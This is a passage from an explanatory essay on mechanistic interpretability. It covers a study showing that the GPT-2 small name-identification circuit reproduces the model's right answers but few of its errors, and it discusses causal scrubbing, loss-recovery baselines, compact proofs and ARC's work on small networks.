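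Two of the circuits score above 1, meaning they favor the right name more strongly than GPT-2 small does. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) had already described an IOI circuit with an average logit difference of 3.62, compared with 3.55 for the full model. Such a circuit probably scores higher because it leaves out something in the model that weakens the preference for the right name.

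The gap between correct and error agreement remained under other kinds of ablation. When the team used activity from a single sentence with three unrelated names instead of an average, the manual circuit's error agreement rose to 40.6% and correct agreement fell to 91.2%. When they replaced each missing component with a constant chosen to keep the circuit's output as close as possible to the model's, the circuit reproduced nearly every right answer but only 10% of the errors.

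### Docstrings and close calls

The clearest exception is the docstring task, in which a small transformer has to name the next argument of a function. The model chose wrongly among 14 candidates on 3,536 of 10,000 prompts. Under mean ablation, one EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of these errors and 65.6% of the right answers. Guessing could not have matched so many errors, so a circuit can evidently capture many of a model's particular mistakes. But this circuit had a faithfulness score of only 0.651. With the constants instead of averages, it did the task well and the gap returned, as it reproduced 89.9% of the right answers but only 60% of the errors.

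Errors are common in the docstring task, which might explain why this circuit reproduced so many of them. However, circuits don't reliably reproduce errors even when they are common. The team also used tasks from *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods. On one set of difficult science questions, Gemma 2 2B was wrong on 38.4% of the examples used to find the circuit. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers on new questions but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

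Another possibility is that the model prefers its wrong answers only slightly, so almost any difference between circuit and model could reverse the choice. Right answers preferred by an equally small margin would be just as easy to reverse. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a right answer for which the gap between the model's top two candidates was the same to within 0.1 logits.

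Comparing right and wrong answers with similar margins between the top two candidates removed several of the gaps on science questions. On the difficult set, a circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 80% of all right answers but only 46.7% of the matched ones, compared with 54.9% of the wrong answers. For that model, the circuit seemed worse at reproducing errors mostly because errors tended to have narrow margins. In Gemma 2 2B, on an easier set of questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained after matching at three circuit sizes.

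On the "Mary" and "John" task, close calls explain very little of the gap between how often a circuit reproduces right answers and how often it reproduces errors. The manual circuit reproduced 94.9% of the matched right answers but only 14.8% of the matched errors. The gap remained after matching for every combination of circuit and ablation that the team tried on this task.

### Trying to recover the errors

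The simplest remedy is to give errors more weight in the circuit search. The team ran ACDC again with half the total weight on sentences that GPT-2 small got wrong. Error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37%, but correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91%. Out of 100,000 sentences, the new circuit would reproduce about 245 more errors but about 7,600 fewer right answers. Searching with 500 errors and 500 right answers had a similar effect, with error agreement at 44.2% and correct agreement at 91.4%.

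Some other improvements were less informative than they looked. Replacing the missing components with activity typical of the model's errors raised error agreement, but adding a constant to the repeated name's logit raised it at least as much. A constant makes the wrong name more likely in every sentence, so it reproduces some errors but can't explain why the model made a mistake in one sentence and not in another.

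On science questions, a circuit in Qwen 2.5 0.5B reproduced more of the model's right and wrong answers when its output was corrected with a separate constant for each answer letter. Agreement with the model rose from 38.5% to 62.8% on wrong answers and from 59.3% to 70.3% on right ones. The circuit may have lost a general preference that the model has for some letters over others, but the correction doesn't show where in the model that preference comes from.

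### Sixty-three additions

Putting back some of what the manual circuit had left out was a more successful remedy. Each of the circuit's 26 nodes is one attention head at one position in the sentence. The team considered 3,574 possible additions, used gradients to pick out promising ones, and tested those by adding them to the circuit. The search favoured additions that reproduced more errors. It penalized larger circuits and any drop of more than half a percentage point in correct agreement. The final circuit has 63 extra nodes, which makes it more than three times as large as the manual one.

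On 26,000 new sentences, the original circuit reproduced 32 of GPT-2 small's 225 errors (14.2%), and the larger circuit reproduced 169 (75.1%). On the sentences GPT-2 small got right, agreement with the model fell by 0.41 points, from 99.34% to 98.93%. The larger circuit therefore reproduced 137 more errors and 106 fewer right answers. Overall agreement rose only from 98.6% to 98.7%, so the improvement on errors is hard to see in that figure. The drop on right answers may be somewhat larger than 0.41 points, because it was 0.85 points in a further check on 5,200 sentences.

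A circuit can agree with the model on one prompt by coincidence. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) explains how a small circuit can match a model exactly on one input while behaving quite differently on others, and how a better circuit may match it less closely on that input. With only two names to choose from, such coincidences must be common. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared their additions with random ones of the same structure, which reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors. A constant in favour of the repeated name, set to lose as many right answers as the additions did, reproduced 20.4%. The chosen additions did much better than either, so they must contain information about which sentences the model gets wrong.

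### How a bone changes the name

One of the recovered errors occurs on the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The right continuation is "Sara", but GPT-2 small prefers "Courtney". In the manual circuit, S-inhibition heads make the name mover heads attend less to the repeated name, and the object being given, here a bone, does not affect which name is chosen.

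The added heads carry information from "bone" to later parts of the network. That information changes how the S-inhibition heads read the record of the repeated name, and so the signal they send to the name movers. The name movers then attend more to "Courtney" and copy it.

To test this, the researchers gave the original circuit only the altered signal from the S-inhibition heads. It then gave the wrong name in 120 of the 137 sentences that the additions had recovered. They also replaced the information that the added heads take from the object word with the corresponding information for "snack", leaving the sentence unchanged. The circuit then gave the right name in 107 of the 137. When they repeated this with the S-inhibition heads' output held fixed, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared. The object therefore influences the choice mainly through these heads, though apparently not only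 through them. It is still unclear why a bone has this effect.

The team found a second route that begins with the correct name. Five first-layer heads change how the model represents that name. As a result, the name movers retrieve it less, and the negative name movers, which lower the logits of the names they attend to, retrieve it more. Restoring this effect alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. The two changes must reproduce some of the same errors, since 120 and 35 add up to more than 137. The larger circuit still misses about a quarter of the model's errors, which the traces don't cover.

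### Earlier tests on individual prompts

Researchers had already suspected that the object matters. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which a circuit differs most from its model. They ran a million combinations of an ordinary prompt and a second prompt that supplied the replacement activity, and measured how far the circuit's output probabilities diverged from the model's. Six of the ten worst combinations for the IOI circuit involved a kiss or a necklace, so they suggested that parts of the model outside the circuit respond to romantic objects. The other four involved a basketball, so romance can't be the whole explanation.

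In all ten of these cases, the model predicted the right name, but in eight of them the circuit's top prediction was "them". Zhang and colleagues found the opposite, but the two studies looked for different things. The divergence between model and circuit is greatest when the model assigns high probability to a token that the circuit gives a low probability, and GPT-2 small probably assigns its highest probabilities when it is right. The earlier study also covered every token in the vocabulary, whereas Zhang and colleagues considered only the two names. Together, the studies suggest that the circuit leaves out part of what the model does, both when it succeeds and when it fails.

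The circuit for the greater-than task did much better, choosing the same year as the model even in its ten worst cases. Zhang and colleagues couldn't measure how often it matched the model's errors, though, because the circuit's developers had reported that the model always chose an acceptable year.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, also found that the IOI circuit matches GPT-2 small on average but not on many individual sentences. On some sentences the circuit recovered far more than 100% of the model's logit difference, and on others a negative percentage. They recommended testing the worst cases as well as the average. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used a stricter test. If a circuit is equivalent to its model, each should score higher than the other on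 about half of the prompts. The IOI circuit and the three other circuits they tested from trained transformers all failed, but two circuits that researchers had built into artificial models passed.

None of these three studies separated the prompts the model got right from those it got wrong. Zhang and colleagues' paper dates from September 2026, and nobody seems to have published a replication or critique yet. Their results cover models of up to 8 billion parameters and tasks with one-token answers, and they have traced the missing errors for only one circuit.

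### Is a circuit supposed to make mistakes?

A defender of the manual circuit could reply that it wasn't meant to reproduce errors. Wang and colleagues defined a faithful circuit as one that performs the task as well as the whole model. A diagram of how a calculator adds can likewise leave out the effects of a low battery. Wu and Barez also distinguish circuits for a capability from circuits for a single query.

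*MIB* scores two similar aims separately and describes both as valid. One score rewards a method for finding components that help the model do the task. The other measures how far circuits of various sizes depart from the model's performance in either direction. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests using the second score to explain everything a model does on a task, including undesirable behaviour. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that this score penalizes methods for correctly identifying components that work against the right answer. The score is also an average, so it can miss the problem with reproducing wrong answers. On the easier science questions, the circuits in Gemma 2 2B scored 0.04, where 0 is perfect, even though some of them had the gaps of 15 to 21 points that remained after matching.

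The reply is reasonable if the circuit is only meant to show one way GPT-2 small's heads can find the right name, because missing the errors would not refute that claim. But Wang and colleagues had a broader aim. They included the negative name movers, which work against the right answer, and they required a complete circuit to contain all the components the model uses for the task.

The skill is also hard to separate from the interference in this case. The object word leads to a wrong answer by changing the signals between heads in the circuit, and those heads presumably receive information about the object in sentences the model gets right as well. In an invented example, the circuit's heads favour the right name by 3 logits in every sentence, while the rest of the model favours the wrong name by 1 logit in most sentences and by 4 in a few. The circuit always gives the right name, but the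 model gets those few sentences wrong. In the other sentences the model's margin is only 2 logits, so the circuit overstates it by half because it leaves out the rest of the model's push towards the wrong name.

Some of what the manual circuit leaves out may help the model succeed. When the researchers replaced the missing activity with activity from one other sentence, the 63 additions raised agreement on errors from 40.9% to 60.9% and agreement on correct answers from 91.4% to 97.7%.

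## What would a complete explanation of a success require?

The manual circuit for "Mary" gives the same answer as GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the sentences the model gets right. Whether it completely explains those successes depends on what counts as a complete explanation, and researchers haven't agreed on that. *AlgZoo* (2026), a paper from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), suggests that confusion about this is one reason why so few people have tried to fully understand even slightly complex networks.

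*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's goal as intelligible algorithms that are "faithful simplifications" of a network. Simpler explanations are usually less faithful, so a standard for completeness has to require some of both qualities. At least five requirements seem reasonable for an explanation of a competence.

### Five requirements

An explanation should state which inputs it covers, so that someone with a new input can tell whether the explanation applies before running the model. The account of modular addition meets this standard because it covers all 12,769 pairs of numbers. The claim that a certain neuron detects French meets it less well. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 online dialogue with Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, Neel Nanda acknowledges that he and his colleagues had studied such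 a neuron only on European Parliament proceedings, and that it probably does something more specific than detecting French. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay that Dan Hendrycks co-wrote, cites a BERT neuron that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence in one dataset and a quite different kind in another.

The proposed mechanism should also be sufficient to do the task alone. Researchers test this by ablating everything else in the model. The five dials in the modular addition network pass, since the network's loss fell when Nanda and colleagues removed everything else from its logits. The circuit for "Mary" fails on a strict reading, because it needs feed-forward layers that the circuit analysis doesn't explain. Even a sufficient mechanism may not be the one the model uses. For example, a short program that returns whichever name occurs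 once would get nearly every sentence right, but its accuracy wouldn't be evidence that GPT-2 small works the same way.

A complete explanation should predict what the model will do on new inputs, including where the skill breaks down. Ideally, researchers would write down their predictions before running the model. The circuit for "Mary" correctly predicted trouble when both names occur twice, but its low error agreement means it misses most of the model's ordinary mistakes. AI Frontiers describes a similar problem in a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one task, but those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. The explanation "training selected for it" also fails this test, because it would lead us to expect right answers everywhere.

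Predictions can also be too broad. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Someone who labelled it "stop" would predict every case in which it is active, but would also expect it to be active in many cases where it isn't. An earlier scoring method still gave that label a high score.

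An explanation that passed the prediction test would cover failures as well as successes, because knowing exactly when a skill works also means knowing when it doesn't. A complete explanation of a skill therefore has to include the errors that researchers often study separately.

An explanation has to be simple, because a table of every input and output would predict a model perfectly without explaining anything. Autoencoders have a similar problem. The OpenAI team points out that one with unlimited features could give every pattern of activity its own feature, and its reconstructions would be perfect but uninformative. Researchers can test simplicity by comparing the length of an explanation with the size of the model, or by removing pieces to see whether anything changes. When Shi and colleagues ran a test of the second kind, the docstring circuit passed, but two of the other circuits they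 studied lost 20% of their connections with little effect. A short explanation can still be hard to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat understanding as a kind of compression, but they concede that a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand.

Finally, the explanation should specify how the parts combine, so that someone who knows what each part does can calculate the result without running the whole model. The formula for modular addition meets this requirement because it adds up the contributions of the five dials to give each logit. A list of labelled features is incomplete if it doesn't specify which answer the model gives when the features support different answers.

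### Swapping activity to test an explanation

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test a whole explanation at once. Researchers write their hypothesis as a diagram of which parts of a network compute what, then swap activations between inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that this shouldn't matter. If the hypothesis is right, the network should do about as well as before.

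Suppose a network has to say whether either of the first two numbers in a list is greater than 3, and the hypothesis is that part A checks the first number and part B checks the second. The lists 5, 6, 7 and 8, 0, 4 both start with a number greater than 3, so part A's activity should be interchangeable between them. Part B's activity should not be, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't. If the hypothesis says that part C is irrelevant, part C's activity can come from any list.

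The researchers score the result as recovered loss. A language model's loss is low when it gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. The score compares the loss after the swaps with the loss of the intact model and with some poor baseline:

*share recovered = (baseline loss − loss with the explanation) ÷ (baseline loss − model's loss)*

If the explanation loses nothing, the share is 100%. If it does no better than the baseline, the share is zero.

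Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. The hypothesis was that two attention heads check that the numbers of opening and closing brackets match and that the sequence starts with an opening bracket, while a third head checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. Adding an account of how the first two heads get their information gave a score of 88%, and adding one for the third head instead gave 84%. Including both accounts lowered the score to 72%. A more detailed explanation allows more swaps, so it has more chances to be wrong.

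The same team tested the standard account of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. In a two-layer model, on text where this strategy often helps, the account recovered only 35% of the loss, so it left out most of what these heads did for the model. The score rose to 86% after the researchers revised the account in several ways, such as letting the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one.

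A high score can still be misleading. Redwood Research warns that causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. It may also score an explanation too highly when the explanation ignores parts of the model that make the right answer less likely, such as the negative name movers.

Shlegeris, a co-author, later commented that the work's main contribution was its negative results, which had led the team to give up interpretability research. He thought other researchers rarely used the method partly because it made their explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that the explanation of modular arithmetic had held up quite well under a similar test.

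### How 98% can leave out most of the progress

The recovered share depends heavily on the baseline. In an invented example, a model's loss rises from 2.0 to 2.1 when an explanation replaces part of the model.

| Baseline | Baseline loss | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The model with an essential part set to zero | 12 | 99% |
| Guessing from how common each word is | 7 | 98% |
| A smaller, weaker model | 2.2 | 50% |

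The explanation is equally good in all three rows. It looks excellent when the baseline is a wrecked model because almost any explanation would, but it accounts for only half of the improvement over the smaller model.

The OpenAI team found an extreme case of this in 2024. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, at a layer about five-sixths of the way through the model. They then replaced the model's running vector at that layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the remaining layers finish the prediction. Compared with setting the vector to zero, the reconstruction recovered 98.2% of the loss. But they would expect the same loss from a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

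The missing 1.8% had reduced GPT-4's loss by as much as the last nine-tenths of its training. This doesn't mean that GPT-4 lost 90% of its abilities, because each further increase in computing power usually reduces loss by a smaller amount. The reconstruction also replaced only one layer, and it records only which features are active, so even a perfect one wouldn't explain how GPT-4 computed those features or used them afterwards.

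Greenblatt and Shlegeris made much the same argument in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* GPT-2 small already closes most of the gap in loss between a model whose activity has been replaced with averages and GPT-4. An explanation could therefore recover most of GPT-4's loss by covering only what GPT-2 small could do, such as basic grammar. One of them estimated that recovering less than 98% of the loss, relative to guessing from single words or pairs of words, would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5. He said he needed to check the figure, but concluded that explanations of large models should recover about 99%.

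By that standard, the results at the time were poor. The participants estimated that replacing induction heads with code that does strict induction would recover 10% to 20% of the loss those heads account for. Nanda's best example was a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses repeated words. His students' explanation recovered 77% of this head's effect across ordinary text, but only 30% to 40% when they specified more precisely which information the head uses to decide where to attend. The critics doubted that 30% to 40% counted as a complete explanation, even for a single head in a small model.

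Nanda replied that ablation puts a model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so some of the lost performance may reflect a clumsy experiment rather than a bad explanation. He also argued that GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 comes mostly from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong. If so, researchers could study those places directly instead of trying to raise an average over all text. The second reply seems stronger for explaining a particular success, but it also implies that the average is a poor measure of whether researchers have explained it.

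### Proving that a model will be right

Compact proofs are a stricter test of an explanation because they use it to guarantee a minimum accuracy. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no feed-forward layers, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

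The mechanism is easy to describe. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number receives by about 3.4, so 63 gets roughly 40 times as much attention as 60. The numbers' order makes almost no difference. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this can affect the answer only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of sequences.

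The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million possible sequences, without considering its mechanism. This takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy. An explanation of the mechanism can make the proof much shorter by showing which cases an investigator doesn't need to check separately.

For the sequence 50, 20, 7, 30, the head outputs a weighted average of what it copies from the four positions, so a mixture of 20 and 7 can't push the network further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. If the network gives the right answer when both middle positions hold 20, and when both hold 7, it must also give the right answer for the mixture. Gross and colleagues therefore had to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. They call the result a cubic proof because its length grows with the cube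 of the number of possible tokens.

The finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size shortened the proof further. A sub-cubic proof assumes the worst case for all the small numbers together instead of checking each one separately.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
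| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, using less of the explanation | 2 million | 34.9% |

The shorter proofs guarantee less because they use the worst case for several parts separately. Suppose two parts of a network contribute 5 and −3 towards the right answer on some inputs, and 1 and 2 on the others. The totals are 2 and 3, so the network is always right. But a proof that uses the worst value of each part separately gets 1 − 3 = −2, which guarantees nothing. Knowing which contributions hardly vary reduces this underestimate. Without that knowledge, the guarantee in the last row falls by half, although the proof is no shorter.

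Gross and colleagues also used proofs of the same kind to compare networks. The guarantee was generally stronger for networks whose attention depended almost entirely on size, as the explanation assumes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this reason, as a test of both accuracy and simplicity. A vague or wrong explanation will give either a long proof or a weak guarantee.

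The method works poorly when small unexplained errors could add up. Attention in these networks comes from multiplying several grids of numbers, each with one main pattern plus leftovers that look like noise. The leftovers mostly don't matter in practice, but a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. This makes the possible error orders of magnitude larger than the real one and the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors fail to build up. If they are right, compact proofs may not be achievable for large models even when researchers understand the main mechanism well. The proofs also gave them no new insights into how the networks work.

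### Estimating accuracy without running the model

A possible way around this is to estimate what the unexplained parts of the network will probably do, rather than the worst they could do. ARC wants to estimate a network's average output from its parameters, without running it on examples. The usual alternative is to run the network on random inputs and average the results, which shows how often it succeeds but not why.

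*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies feed-forward networks with random parameters. Its method starts with a description of the possible inputs and calculates how each layer changes that description. The simplest version tracks little more than the average activity of each neuron. More accurate versions also track how pairs of neurons vary together, and then larger groups. The method treats anything it doesn't track as if it followed a bell curve.

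In networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions of the method reduced the squared error by a factor of about 1,000 compared with sampling that used the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, the reduction was a factor of 10 to 100, and with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method was especially good with rare events. Using about as much computation as running 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities a hundred times too small for that many samples to measure, with a typical error under 30%.

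A random network has no skill to explain, so this work addresses only how parts combine. Wu and colleagues have no comparable guarantees for trained networks. They expect that a method for trained networks would have to separate the structure training produced from what still looks random, and that it might need a record of the training. They also conjecture that some method of this type can match any other way of estimating a network's behaviour. If so, one could, for example, estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play. There is little evidence yet for this broad claim.

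### A network with 432 parameters

ARC has also tried to explain trained networks, and most of its progress has been on extremely small ones. The models in AlgZoo have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, whereas GPT-2 small has over 100 million. The models ARC has studied most are trained to read a list of numbers and give the position of the second-largest.

The smallest of these has 10 parameters and compares two numbers by multiplying each by a positive amount and subtracting one product from the other. The multipliers depend on which of six cases the inputs fall into. In four cases, they guarantee a right answer. In the other two, the multipliers differ by about one part in 2,000, so the network can make a mistake only when the two numbers are almost equal. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands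 of examples to be as accurate.

To decide whether this was a full explanation, the researchers measured how much it left to chance. They count surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly guessing a coin toss. Their explanation relies on 14 yes-or-no facts about the parameters, four comparisons between multipliers, and two near-equalities worth about 11 bits each, for a total of 40 bits. If that total is no more than the number of bits training needed to select the network, the explanation accounts for the network's success as well as anyone could expect. They think 40 bits plausibly meets this standard. A list of every input and its result would fail, because each right answer would add to the surprise.

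They believe they more or less understand a 32-parameter network that reads three numbers. The next network they studied closely has 16 neurons and 432 parameters, reads ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out what five of its neurons do. Several of these track the largest number so far while ignoring one position, which helps to find the second-largest number. For the list 3, 9, 7, the largest number is 9 if you ignore the 3 or the 7, but 7, the second-largest, if you ignore the 9.

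The researchers then used this idea to hand-design a network that is right 99% of the time. But their network needs 22 neurons, while the trained one has only 16, and they couldn't match most of those 16 to anything in their design. Their explanation therefore shows one way to do the task and part of how the trained network does it. They couldn't use it to estimate the trained network's 95.3% accuracy, because their approximations became less accurate for more complicated neurons. They have challenged other researchers to find a method that estimates this accuracy as efficiently as sampling does.

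ARC regards such a result as practically a prerequisite for fully explaining a language model, since language models can easily do these tasks. That may be too strict, because a large model may do some things in a tidy way that a tiny network has no room for, as the extra neurons in the hand-built version suggest. But it is hard to be confident about explaining a model with billions of parameters when one with 432 is still so difficult to explain.

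### Is a full explanation possible?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms in any network that generalizes, meaning one that does well on inputs it wasn't trained on. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They reason that a network can generalize only by picking up regularities in its training data, and anything regular has a shorter description than a list of every case. The conjecture also assumes that people can understand such a description. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless the conjecture is true.

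Fully explaining the 432-parameter network, and then explaining steadily larger ones, would support the conjecture. Failure to find such explanations would be harder to interpret, because the conjecture includes no estimate of how long the search should take. The clearest evidence against it would be a network that generalizes well but has no adequate description much shorter than its parameters.

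Hendrycks and his co-author expect most large models to be roughly like that. In AI Frontiers, they point out that a leading model's parameters fill terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph. If such a short description were possible, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model. Shortening the explanation also means dropping unusual cases, which are often the ones that matter for safety. The two writers would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather systems instead of molecules.

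It is unreasonable to require an explanation of a model to fit in a paragraph, since nobody expects to explain the human body in one either. Much of a model's size may also go to storing separate facts, and one could explain how it looks facts up without listing them all. Still, the argument about unusual cases fits the "Mary" example, where a simple circuit reproduced the model's right answers but not most of its errors. Hendrycks would have to reconsider if researchers explained a skill in a large model from its components and correctly predicted its rare failures. His case would be stronger if studying overall patterns consistently predicted behavior better than tracing components.

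ARC's work suggests that there might be a complete explanation that people can't follow. An algorithm could estimate a network's accuracy from its parameters and account for every bit of surprise, but produce only pages of numbers. ARC accepts this, and says that its approach may not count as "interpretability". Such a result would satisfy an engineer who needs a guarantee, but it would leave Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture unproven.

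Nanda doubts that explanations need to be complete. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* he argues that the gist of a mechanism, or one important part of it, may be enough to be useful. He and colleagues returned to this pragmatic view in 2025. He would be notably less optimistic about the field if explanations had to recover 99% of performance, because he expects models to consist largely of dull rules of thumb that interact in messy ways. But he thinks that proving a model safe by listing all its features would require something like 99.9%.

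On this view, an explanation counts only if it helps people do something better than the best alternative method would. Results so far are mixed. AI Frontiers reports that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and that Google DeepMind gave them lower priority in 2025. Shlegeris, who is much more pessimistic than Nanda about full explanations, also recommends judging methods by their results on practical tasks.

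A test proposed in the dialogue would suit explanations of success particularly well. Researchers would choose a task that a large model does far better than a small one, explain how the large model does it, and add that explanation to the small model. The goal would be to close 80% of the performance gap. An explanation that covered only what both models could already do would not improve the small model.
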